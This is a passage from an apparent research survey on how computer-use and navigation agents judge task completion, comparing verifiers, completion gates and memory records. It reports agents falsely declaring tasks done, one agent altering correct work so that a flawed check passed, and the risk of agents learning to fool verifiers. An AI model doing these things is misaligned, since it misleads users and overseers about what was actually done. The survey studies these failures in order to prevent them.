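| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.5 exposed a smaller share of its errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because a strong model's errors are harder to find. GPT-5.5's passes were more reliable only because more of its first solutions were right. If 12% of its first solutions had been right, as with Qwen, and its checks had worked as before, only about 20% of its passes would have been right.

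This study counts a check as a pass if its result matches what the check expected, even if it covers only one of the task's requirements. In one task, an agent had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, a proof checker, and compile it. The first version failed to compile, but the second compiled after the agent corrected the faulty step. Compiling covers almost everything this task requires. But a script that waits for a database to start can pass a syntax check and still look for the wrong database.

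Luo and colleagues don't report separate figures for narrow and thorough checks, so it is unclear how many of the misleading passes came from narrow ones. The 51.5% applies to the first complete solution, not the final DONE. The agents kept working after their first checks, and the average share of runs with a correct solution rose from 31.9% to 57.3% by the end.

Training can improve how a model checks and repairs its work after reaching a complete solution. Luo and colleagues let a small model work until it had a complete solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and then trained the small model on those checks and repairs. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% when it was trained on the stronger model's complete runs. Part of the gain came from better first solutions, even though the training covered only what happened after them.

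### Google's VeriCUA: searching for evidence

In October 2026, two groups published verifiers named VeriCUA. Google's *VeriCUA*, developed with the University of Hong Kong, can read saved state directly. The Tsinghua *VeriCUA*, from Southwest Jiaotong University, Tsinghua University and other institutions, trains a judge that sends another model to explore the program's interface. Both start after the agent's run has ended, so their accuracy figures don't show how an agent would respond to a rejection.

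Google's system first explores the machine to learn where the application keeps its data. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and looks for evidence in the record of the run, on the current screen and in saved state. The agent's claim that it has finished can prompt a search but never counts as proof. One confirmation from saved state is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it as unmet requires two separate checks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

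In one phone task, the agent had to record a single video but recorded three. The phone's media store showed all three, and Google's system rejected the run. But a screenshot judge accepted it, as did a test script that a model had written for the task.

The table compares the single-call screenshot judge from the previous section with Google's system, in that order. All the verifiers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions count as rejections.

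| Benchmark | Agreement with hidden check | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs accepted | Accepted runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% → 90.5% | 15.4% → 7.7% | 69.7% → 87.9% | 79% → 91% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% → 79.5% | 27.9% → 13.9% | 75.0% → 71.3% | 68% → 80% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% → 86.4% | 24.8% → 5.4% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 43% → 77% |

Google's system abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. On OSWorld, it accepted 28 runs that the hidden check had marked as failed, but the check was probably wrong about roughly 18 of them. Correcting for those errors, the system would have wrongly accepted only about 5% of failed runs.

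One experiment on AndroidWorld tested the verifier with and without access to saved state. Using only the interface, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. With access to files and databases, these figures rose to 82% and 87.9%, while the number of wrong acceptances stayed at three. Saved state mainly helped the verifier confirm successes that the screen left uncertain, so a completion gate that checks it should block fewer correct DONEs.

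A pass took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens on AndroidWorld, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for the generated script. The researchers consider their system better suited to selecting training data than to interactive use. The delay would matter less at the end of an hour-long office task, but if a gate rejected several DONEs, the delay would recur with each check.

### The Tsinghua VeriCUA: learning when to look

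In Tsinghua's *VeriCUA*, a judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, lists the conditions for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If none is violated but some are unresolved, it sends the unresolved ones to a probe, a second model that operates the program and returns evidence. The probe gets up to two rounds of 15 steps. Training updates only the judge.

The judge's reward depends on whether its verdict is right and whether it used the probe:

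| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Reaching no verdict earns −1.0. Suppose the judge would be right with probability *q* if it decided now and with probability *q*′ after probing. If it always reaches a verdict, its expected rewards are 1.7*q* − 0.7 and *q*′ − 0.3, so probing pays when

*q*′ > 1.7*q* − 0.4.

At *q* = 0.6, probing is worthwhile if it raises the probability above 0.62. Once *q* exceeds about 0.82, even a probe that always reveals the truth isn't worth using. This is a sensible way to save effort when judging thousands of training runs. A gate that protects a payment would need a much larger penalty for wrong verdicts, or it would learn to accept risks of up to 18% without probing.

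A four-billion-parameter judge trained on OSWorld agreed with the hidden check in 82.0% of cases there, 77.5% on the phone benchmark MobileWorld and 62.8% on WebArena-Verified. It averaged 74.1% across the three benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 as judge, and used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens. Without probing, its agreement on OSWorld was 74.1%.

Part of the improvement came from telling the probe where to look. To verify that an agent had disabled the Presenter Console in a presentation program, the trained judge directed the probe to the options under the Tools menu, and the probe confirmed the setting in two steps. When a baseline judge told the probe only what to check, the probe hadn't found the setting after nine steps.

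The two systems' OSWorld figures aren't comparable because they come from different runs, and the Tsinghua study kept only runs that gave the same result in six replays.

### Using verdicts as rewards

An agent might learn to finish tasks more reliably if a verifier's verdicts serve as its rewards. The Tsinghua group trained a small agent this way and counted how many of 280 OSWorld tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The count rose from 123 (43.9%) to 132 (47.1%). With rewards from the untrained version of the judge, it rose to 128, so the judge's training accounts for only four of the nine extra tasks. The trained judge called for the probe in only about 4% of its decisions during this training, so nearly all the rewards were based on recorded screenshots.

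*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with a verifier that uses only recorded runs. One model selects milestones, a second checks each one, a third looks for gaps in the evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict. In one run, an agent had to add a line to the top of a note in a phone text editor. The individual steps looked acceptable, but the third model found that the agent hadn't saved the file and had put the cursor in the wrong place.

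Training with OS-Themis as the reward raised Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 45.3% to 51.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 47.6% to 54.7%. A verdict took 118 seconds and about 165,000 input tokens on average, but the training system could evaluate one run while the agent continued with others.

Li and colleagues also show mathematically why accepting failed runs harms training. They define *ρ* as the share of successful runs that the verifier rewards and *α* as the share of failed runs that it rewards. In a simplified model with one good and one bad run, the expected training update towards the good run is proportional to *ρ* − *α*, so it is zero when the verifier rewards failed runs at the same rate as successful ones.

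They made their verifier strict for this reason. On their benchmark, strictness lowered *ρ* from 88.4% to 82.3% and *α*, calculated from the published precision, from about 14.6% to 6.3%. *ρ* − *α* therefore rose only from about 74 to 76 points. With the stricter verifier, a larger share of the rewards are correct, but in this model the training signal is hardly stronger.

Neither study counts the trained agents' false or missed DONEs, and a higher success rate doesn't show that these errors became rarer. The rewards, like OSWorld's own score, also give an agent little reason to admit failure, because a false DONE can earn the full reward and admitting failure can't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn to produce screens that mislead the verifier.

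They also used OS-Themis to decide whether an agent should try a task again, with at most three attempts. Success rose by 8.6 points for the 4B model and 5.8 points for the 8B model, more than with two simpler judges. The test didn't include agents that retried without a judge, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

### Does the check help, or only the extra steps?

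*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by continuing the same saved runs in different ways. Its agents work with Slack, the file service Box, a calendar and the project tracker Linear, reading and changing data through programming interfaces, without a screen.

The researchers saved each of 44 runs twice, once when the agent ended it and once early on, after the first round in which it had tried to change something. From each saved point, they compared four policies:

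- Actor stop delivers the result when the agent says it is finished.
- Neutral continuation asks the agent twice to keep checking and to preserve valid work, and then delivers the result.
- The program gate delivers the result if it passes a program that a model wrote earlier for the same instruction.
- The model gate delivers the result if a fresh model call approves it after reading the data.

Both gates allow up to two more rounds of work and withhold the result if it still doesn't pass. After a rejection, the agent learns only that the check has not accepted the outcome.

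The table shows the correct results from the early saves. Actor stop delivers nothing at those saves because the agent hasn't finished. The agents ran on two DeepSeek models.

| | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Already correct when saved | 6 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Delivered correctly with neutral continuation | 20 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Delivered correctly with the program gate | 17 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
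| Delivered correctly with the model gate | 20 of 22 | 21 of 22 |

When the agents ended their own runs, 20 of Flash's results and all 22 of Pro's were correct. All of these stayed correct under neutral continuation, but the program gate again delivered only 17 for Flash and 16 for Pro.

The program gate did badly because some programs still relied on details of the data they were written on. In one Linear task, the agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the result because it checked for an older team. The agent then moved two issues to the old team and the program accepted them, so the gate turned a correct DONE into a false one. Across all 88 saved points, the program gate withheld 17 final results, 13 of which were correct.

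Testing the programs on the current data would have exposed most of these problems. Of the 33 programs that made no mistakes on such tests, 32 led to correct deliveries from both saved points, compared with one of the 11 that made mistakes. These tests need examples with known outcomes, which an ordinary user rarely has.

The gates had little room to help in the experiment because the agents were right in 42 of the 44 cases when they stopped by themselves. A gate could prevent at most two false DONEs but could spoil 42 correct ones. On OSWorld 2.0, where most tasks fail, there is much more room for a gate to help. StateAct's gate also gives a reason for each rejection, whereas Ning and colleagues deliberately left reasons out.

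Removing StateAct's gate also removes the extra rounds of work, so some of the four additional successes may be due to those rounds. A test of the gate would need to give the agent the same number of extra rounds with a neutral message.

### Where access to the machine is not enough

Researchers control the machines in these experiments. Google's VeriCUA had administrator access to its Android emulator and could read every data store that the hidden check could. A gate for a bank's website could normally read only what the customer's account shows. When Google's system worked from recorded WebArena runs without access to the live sites, it could not settle 23% of cases from the evidence, and for those it used a first judgment from the recording.

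Checking can also change what it is meant to check. Google's system uses a fixed list of commands for reading data and compares the relevant files before and after. It reads the clipboard last because that disturbs the screen. The Tsinghua probe has to click through the live program, and its only safeguard is an instruction not to save, edit or delete anything. StateAct blocks the gate's file editor but leaves it a shell, which can in principle change files too.

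On an emulator, the verifier can work from a saved copy of the machine, which Google's researchers restored in about 15 seconds. An online account usually has no such copy, so if the verifier accidentally changes a setting and then rejects the DONE, the agent has to continue from the altered state.

For some goals, appearance matters more than the stored data. A file can contain the right chart data while the labels overlap. In a video-editing task, several judges accepted the run because the agent had exported the video, but Google's VeriCUA checked a preview frame and found the text at the top instead of in the centre. On a set of mostly difficult AndroidWorld runs, adding a visual pass to three non-visual passes raised VeriCUA's agreement with the hidden check from about 81% to 87%.

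Other goals depend on what the agent and the user tell each other. StateAct fully completed none of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that require a person's input, because it never asks for any, while GPT-5.5 with the benchmark's ordinary setup completed 16.7%. A completed form may look the same whether the agent asked the user for a missing detail or invented it, so a gate that checks only the instruction and the machine may be unable to tell which happened.

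## State summaries and memory: whether they help an agent know when to stop

A record of the run can hold information that neither the screen nor the saved state shows, and it can remind the agent of what it has already done. *ProBench* (2025), a phone benchmark, describes a task to find apartments in New York City and filter for those with three bedrooms. Qwen2.5-VL-72B applied the filter but then didn't recognise that it had. An agent that makes this mistake may apply the filter again or never decide that it has finished.

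Many agent designs assume that an agent with a record of what it has done and what remains will not stop early or repeat itself. Few studies test this by counting stopping errors.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose an agent has to rename a sheet to "Costs", make its header row bold and export the workbook as a PDF. It has renamed the sheet, made the row bold and opened the export window, but it hasn't clicked Export.

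| Kind of record | What the agent carries into the next step |
|---|---|
| Raw history | The last few screenshots and the agent's response to each |
| Running summary | "Renamed the sheet, made the header bold, opened the export window" |
| Checklist of requirements | Sheet renamed: verified. Header bold: verified. PDF saved: pending |
| Progress estimate | "Nearly finished, only the export remains" |

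All of these can mislead the agent. A raw history of four steps may no longer include the renaming. If a running summary wrongly says "exported the PDF", the agent may later have no screenshot left that contradicts it. A checklist omits any requirement the agent overlooked when writing it, and a progress estimate may be only an impression.

Systems often combine several kinds of state summary and memory. In *GUI-Rise* (2025), the agent estimates its progress before each action and updates a separate history summary afterwards. The supervisor in GameBoyWorlds summarises short segments of play, and VLAA-GUI uses a checklist of success criteria.

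### What would test the claim

A direct test would run the same model on the same tasks with the same step budget, with and without the record, and report false and missed DONEs separately. It would also need a control that replaces the record with equally long text that doesn't track progress, because extra text and extra model calls can change an agent's behaviour by themselves.

A summary can raise an agent's success rate without making its DONE more reliable. In the first section's constructed example, the agent issued 80 DONEs in 100 runs, and 50 were correct. Suppose a summary turned the ten unfinished runs into five correct and five false DONEs. The success rate would rise by five points, but precision would fall from 62.5% to 61.1% (55 of 90).

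### Longer histories and progress notes

Lee and Choi come closest to this test on a desktop because they sorted failed runs by type. They gave their two small models 0, 1 or 4 past steps and a budget of 50 steps. With a longer history, some failures shifted from running out of steps to falsely signalling completion.

An agent that can see its last few actions has a better chance of noticing that it is stuck. It then moves on and reaches the point where it must judge whether the task is complete, but the history doesn't seem to help with that judgment. The history also includes the agent's own responses, so a mistaken belief that a step worked may carry over to the next decision. Lee and Choi did not test these explanations for the result.

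They also tried written progress notes with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Before every action, a separate call to the model described the progress so far, any suspected problem, what to avoid repeating, where to go next and whether declaring the task complete looked unsafe. The action prompt then included these notes as guidance that the model could ignore.

The small drop in success, from 35.31% to 33.30% (about seven tasks), was uneven. Success fell from 48.2% to 36.4% on everyday programs but rose from 36.7% to 50.0% on the 24 operating-system tasks. A single run is weak evidence of harm, but nothing suggests a benefit. The model also wrote each note from scratch, using recent screenshots and actions, instead of updating a lasting record. The experiment therefore tests repeated progress estimates and provides little evidence about a checklist that keeps early results.

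In GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues varied how many past rounds Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B could see. Each round contained the prompt, the screenshot, the model's reasoning and its action. One version of the agent chose named actions such as "jump", and the other used the mouse and keyboard directly.

| Past rounds | Progress with named actions | Progress with mouse and keyboard | Seconds per step (named / mouse and keyboard) |
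|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.3% | 5.5 / 7.2 |
| 1 | 30.1% | 29.0% | 6.8 / 10.1 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 28.7% | 8.6 / 12.8 |

When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times, progress had a standard deviation of 0.5 points with named actions and 0.7 with the mouse and keyboard. The gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance, and the loss of 1.6 points is only somewhat more convincing. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a list of clicks and key presses is harder to interpret than a list of named actions. These figures measure progress in the game, not whether the agent knows when to stop, because GameWorld ends a run automatically when the agent reaches the target.

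### Gains in overall success

Larger gains come from systems that store more than the last few steps. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) tested its components on 40 phone tasks that depend on memory. First-attempt success rose from 5.0% to 22.5% when the agent compressed its earlier history, and from 5.0% to 17.5% when it instead stored facts from the screen. With all the components together, it reached 40.0%. But with three attempts per task, the agent with compression alone completed only two more tasks than the agent without it. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) found that phone agents were nearly unusable without short-term memory.

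These results show that agents need some record on tasks where they must remember information, but not whether the agents stopped at the right time. An agent that forgets a phone number will fail however well it judges completion. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), which tests another task-state memory, scores both premature termination and an exhausted budget as zero, so its success rates can't separate the two. *Mem-W* (2026) reports that its agent exhausted the step budget less often with memory. This is only indirect evidence of better stopping, since Lee and Choi saw exhausted runs turn into false DONEs.

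*LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) ran four existing desktop agents on OSWorld with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and used GPT-5.6-sol to label the failures. Termination failures appeared in 78.6% of the failed runs, more than any other kind. The label doesn't distinguish false DONEs from missed ones.

The LocalLSTC agent carries three things from step to step: the current subgoal with its unmet constraints, the evidence collected so far, and feedback from errors or rejected DONEs. After every step, the model compares the outcome with the intended effect and adds the result to the evidence. When the agent proposes DONE, a final check uses this evidence to accept or reject the proposal.

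| Version of LocalLSTC | Success rate on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Full system | 47.6% |
| Without the final check | 44.7% |
| Without the step-by-step evidence summaries | 43.0% |
| Without the persistent subgoal | 38.0% |

At a budget of 50 steps, two runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and each ablation was run only once, so the effects of the final check and the evidence summaries could be due to chance. The persistent subgoal has a clearer effect, but it may help by keeping the agent's plan steady rather than by improving its judgment of when the task is done.

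Li and colleagues also counted how often the agent stalled or repeated itself. This happened in 4.5% of tasks with the full system, 4.3% without the part that plans from the stored state, and 4.6% without the part that updates it. By this measure, the record did not prevent repetition. After a stall, the average score was 34.3% with the full system, 18.8% without the planning part, and 11.8% without the updating part. The agent seems to have recovered better with the full system, although a rate of 4.5% corresponds to only about 17 tasks.

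Rejected DONEs were more common with the full system (32.1% of tasks) than without planning from the stored state (19.3%). The full system is more capable, so it may have reached the point of proposing DONE more often. Even with the record, the agent sometimes proposed DONE before the final check was satisfied.

### A checklist that only the verifier can tick

In the LocalLSTC comparison, the same model wrote the record and acted on it. The record in *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated. The acting model can propose that a requirement is complete, but only a verifier can change its status, after looking at files, command outputs, web addresses or the screen.

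In one task, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the wallpaper. It appeared to have exported the image, but the verifier found no matching file and left the requirement pending. The agent moved on to the wallpaper only after a later search of the disk found the extracted image. If the export had been recorded as done the first time, the agent would have tried to use a file that didn't exist.

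With Qwen3.5-27B, StructAgent completed 62.2% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 31.6% for the model alone. This compares the whole system with the model alone, so it doesn't show how much the checklist contributed. Another system, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with the same model.

Wu and colleagues also tested the verifier separately on 354 final states, comparing it with one that saw only screenshots. The verifier accepted 81% of successful runs, compared with 67% for the screenshot-only verifier. Precision, calculated from their published figures, was about 72% to 73% for both. The additional evidence therefore helped the verifier recognise finished work, which should reduce missed DONEs, but it did not make an accepted DONE more likely to be correct.

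The same design works in Minecraft, where the verifier reads the player's inventory and counts a subgoal such as crafting one iron pickaxe as complete only when the pickaxe is there. The results are again overall success rates. StructAgent succeeded in 76% of tasks, compared with a published 59% for an earlier agent, Optimus-1, though it did worse on stone tools (70% against 92%).

### Navigation agents that verify before they remember

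Several navigation systems from 2026 check a stop signal before they update their memory. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Progress*, split a route instruction into subtasks. A small model walks each part and signals STOP, and a larger model then looks at the images from that part and gives one of three verdicts:

- If the subtask is complete, the system stores the landmarks and the current position and moves on.
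- If it is unfinished but the agent is on the route, the system records the confirmed progress and continues.
- If the agent has left the route, the memory stays unchanged, and the agent returns to the last confirmed position and tries again.

The small model also learned to estimate its progress by describing what it had done, what remained and whether it had gone off course. The table shows results on R2R-CE, a set of indoor routes, as the components are added one at a time. The gap is the share of episodes in which the agent came close enough to the goal at some point but did not end there.

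| Version | Came within range | Ended within range | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with subtasks | 64.8% | 55.5% | 9.3 |
| Plus training on corrected actions | 69.3% | 61.7% | 7.6 |
| Plus training on progress | 71.7% | 66.7% | 5.0 |
| Plus verification and recovery | 73.9% | 67.5% | 6.4 |

Progress training reduced the gap by about a third, which is some of the best evidence that tracking progress helps an agent stop at its goal. Zhou and colleagues also show two agents without this training, one that walked past its target and one that stopped too soon, but these are single examples. The training also added about 200,000 samples, so the benefit may not come only from the ability to estimate progress.

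Verification and recovery raised success by 0.8 points here and by 1.7 points on the longer routes of RxR-CE, but the gap widened slightly. Some agents may have passed the goal while walking back to an earlier position, or the verifier may have rejected a correct stop.

Two other navigation systems share the name NavHarness. The one from Harbin (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every local goal a question that the agent must be able to answer from what it sees. If the question requires a green sofa and a doorway to be visible after a turn, seeing the sofa alone isn't enough. The system compresses its history only after verifying a goal, so the details of unfinished work stay available.

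Shi and colleagues ran the same system with and without these summaries, on 100 episodes per benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Success without summaries | Success with summaries | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, R2R-CE | 67.0% | 66.0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, RxR-CE | 34.0% | 32.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6-Astra, R2R-CE | 79.0% | 77.0% | 6% |
| GPT-6-Astra, RxR-CE | 82.5% | 81.0% | 4% |

The summaries saved text and did not improve success. The small losses could be chance, but they all point the same way.

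The version without summaries also affected stopping differently for the two models. On R2R-CE, the gap between how often the agent came within range of the goal and how often it ended there fell from 7.4 points with an ordinary coding agent to 2.5 with this version for GPT-5.6-Sol, but rose from 1.0 to 2.5 for GPT-6-Astra. Because this version does not compress the history, any improvement for Sol must have come from the local goals and their verification.

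### What a useful record contains

*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the Adelaide system in 2,669 searches, with agents looking for a series of objects in the same house. The system keeps a map, a list of earlier tasks and detailed notes on each search. If a search gets stuck, the system starts a new conversation and passes on a structured note. This note separates places the agent has visited from places it has ruled out, gives the evidence, and lists options it hasn't tried.

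All the versions below used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget for each task.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.5% |
| Restart with an ordinary summary of the same length | 73.2% |
| Restart with an empty note | 72.9% |
| No restarts | 71.1% |
| Restart with a note from another task | 68.5% |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 66.8% |
| New conversation for each task, no stored memory | 58.9% |
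| One continuous conversation for all tasks | 54.9% |

An ordinary summary was hardly better than an empty note, and a note from the wrong task was worse than both. The continuous conversation, which kept the most raw history, did worst. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and observations compete with information about the current task.

The difference between "visited" and "ruled out" matters for any search, because an agent that has walked through a bedroom hasn't necessarily looked behind its open door. In one case, an agent failed to find a mirror and noted an unchecked wall behind such a door. The shorter house summary omitted the wall, which led a later search to the wrong mirror. After a restart, the agent went back to the detailed notes and found the wall.

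This study also tests false DONEs almost directly. A judge checked the agent's first request to stop and refused it in 11% of tasks with the full system and 20% with a version that had no stored memory. About three-quarters of the refusals were right in each case, so the judge caught a false stop in roughly 8% of tasks with memory and 15% without.

The drop in false stops may not mean that memory helped the agent judge its own success. The version without memory also failed about twice as often (37.6% of tasks against 18.5%), so false stops may have become rarer because more searches succeeded. The full system also adds mapping and restarts, and the comparison doesn't count goals that the agent reached without asking to stop.

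### When a false completion enters the record

A false DONE normally affects one task, but it can affect later tasks too if the agent stores it as a success. Suppose an agent stops at the wrong dresser and records that it has found the right one. The next time someone asks for that dresser, the agent may rely on the record and return to the wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues tested a safeguard against this. After the agent stops, a judge adds its own verdict to the record, next to the agent's claim. The verdict can't change the score of the task that has just ended, so it can affect success only through later tasks. Without the verdict, success fell from 81.5% to 79.0%, a loss of 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.5).

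| | Without the judge's verdict | With the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the next task after a true record | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| Success on the next task after a false record | 61.4% | 66.7% |

The verdict made the most difference after a false record, as expected. The low success rates in the second row aren't entirely due to the false record, though, because a house where one search goes wrong may also be harder to search in general.

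The judge makes mistakes too. About 94% of the claims it confirmed were true, compared with 82.6% of all claims. True claims that it wrongly rejected made up 4.1% of all claims, and these rejections could make the agent search again for something it had already found. If the judge accepts a false claim, the error can spread into the house notes, and correcting one entry doesn't necessarily correct the copies.

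A record can also become false after a correct check. An agent may verify that a spreadsheet contains the right total and then overwrite it while working on something else. StructAgent has an "invalidated" status for such cases, but the verifier must detect the change. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs and found that errors in verifying the state were the most common type. These included accepting weak evidence, missing finished work and failing to detect that a later action had undone an earlier result.

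Stored examples from other tasks carry a similar risk. *EchoTrail-GUI* (2025) gives phone agents recordings of earlier runs as guidance, after a critic model has removed the poor ones. Without this filter, the agent did worse than with no memory. Like most of the evidence on memory, this result is an overall success rate, so it doesn't show whether the bad examples made the agent stop too early, continue too long or take the wrong steps.
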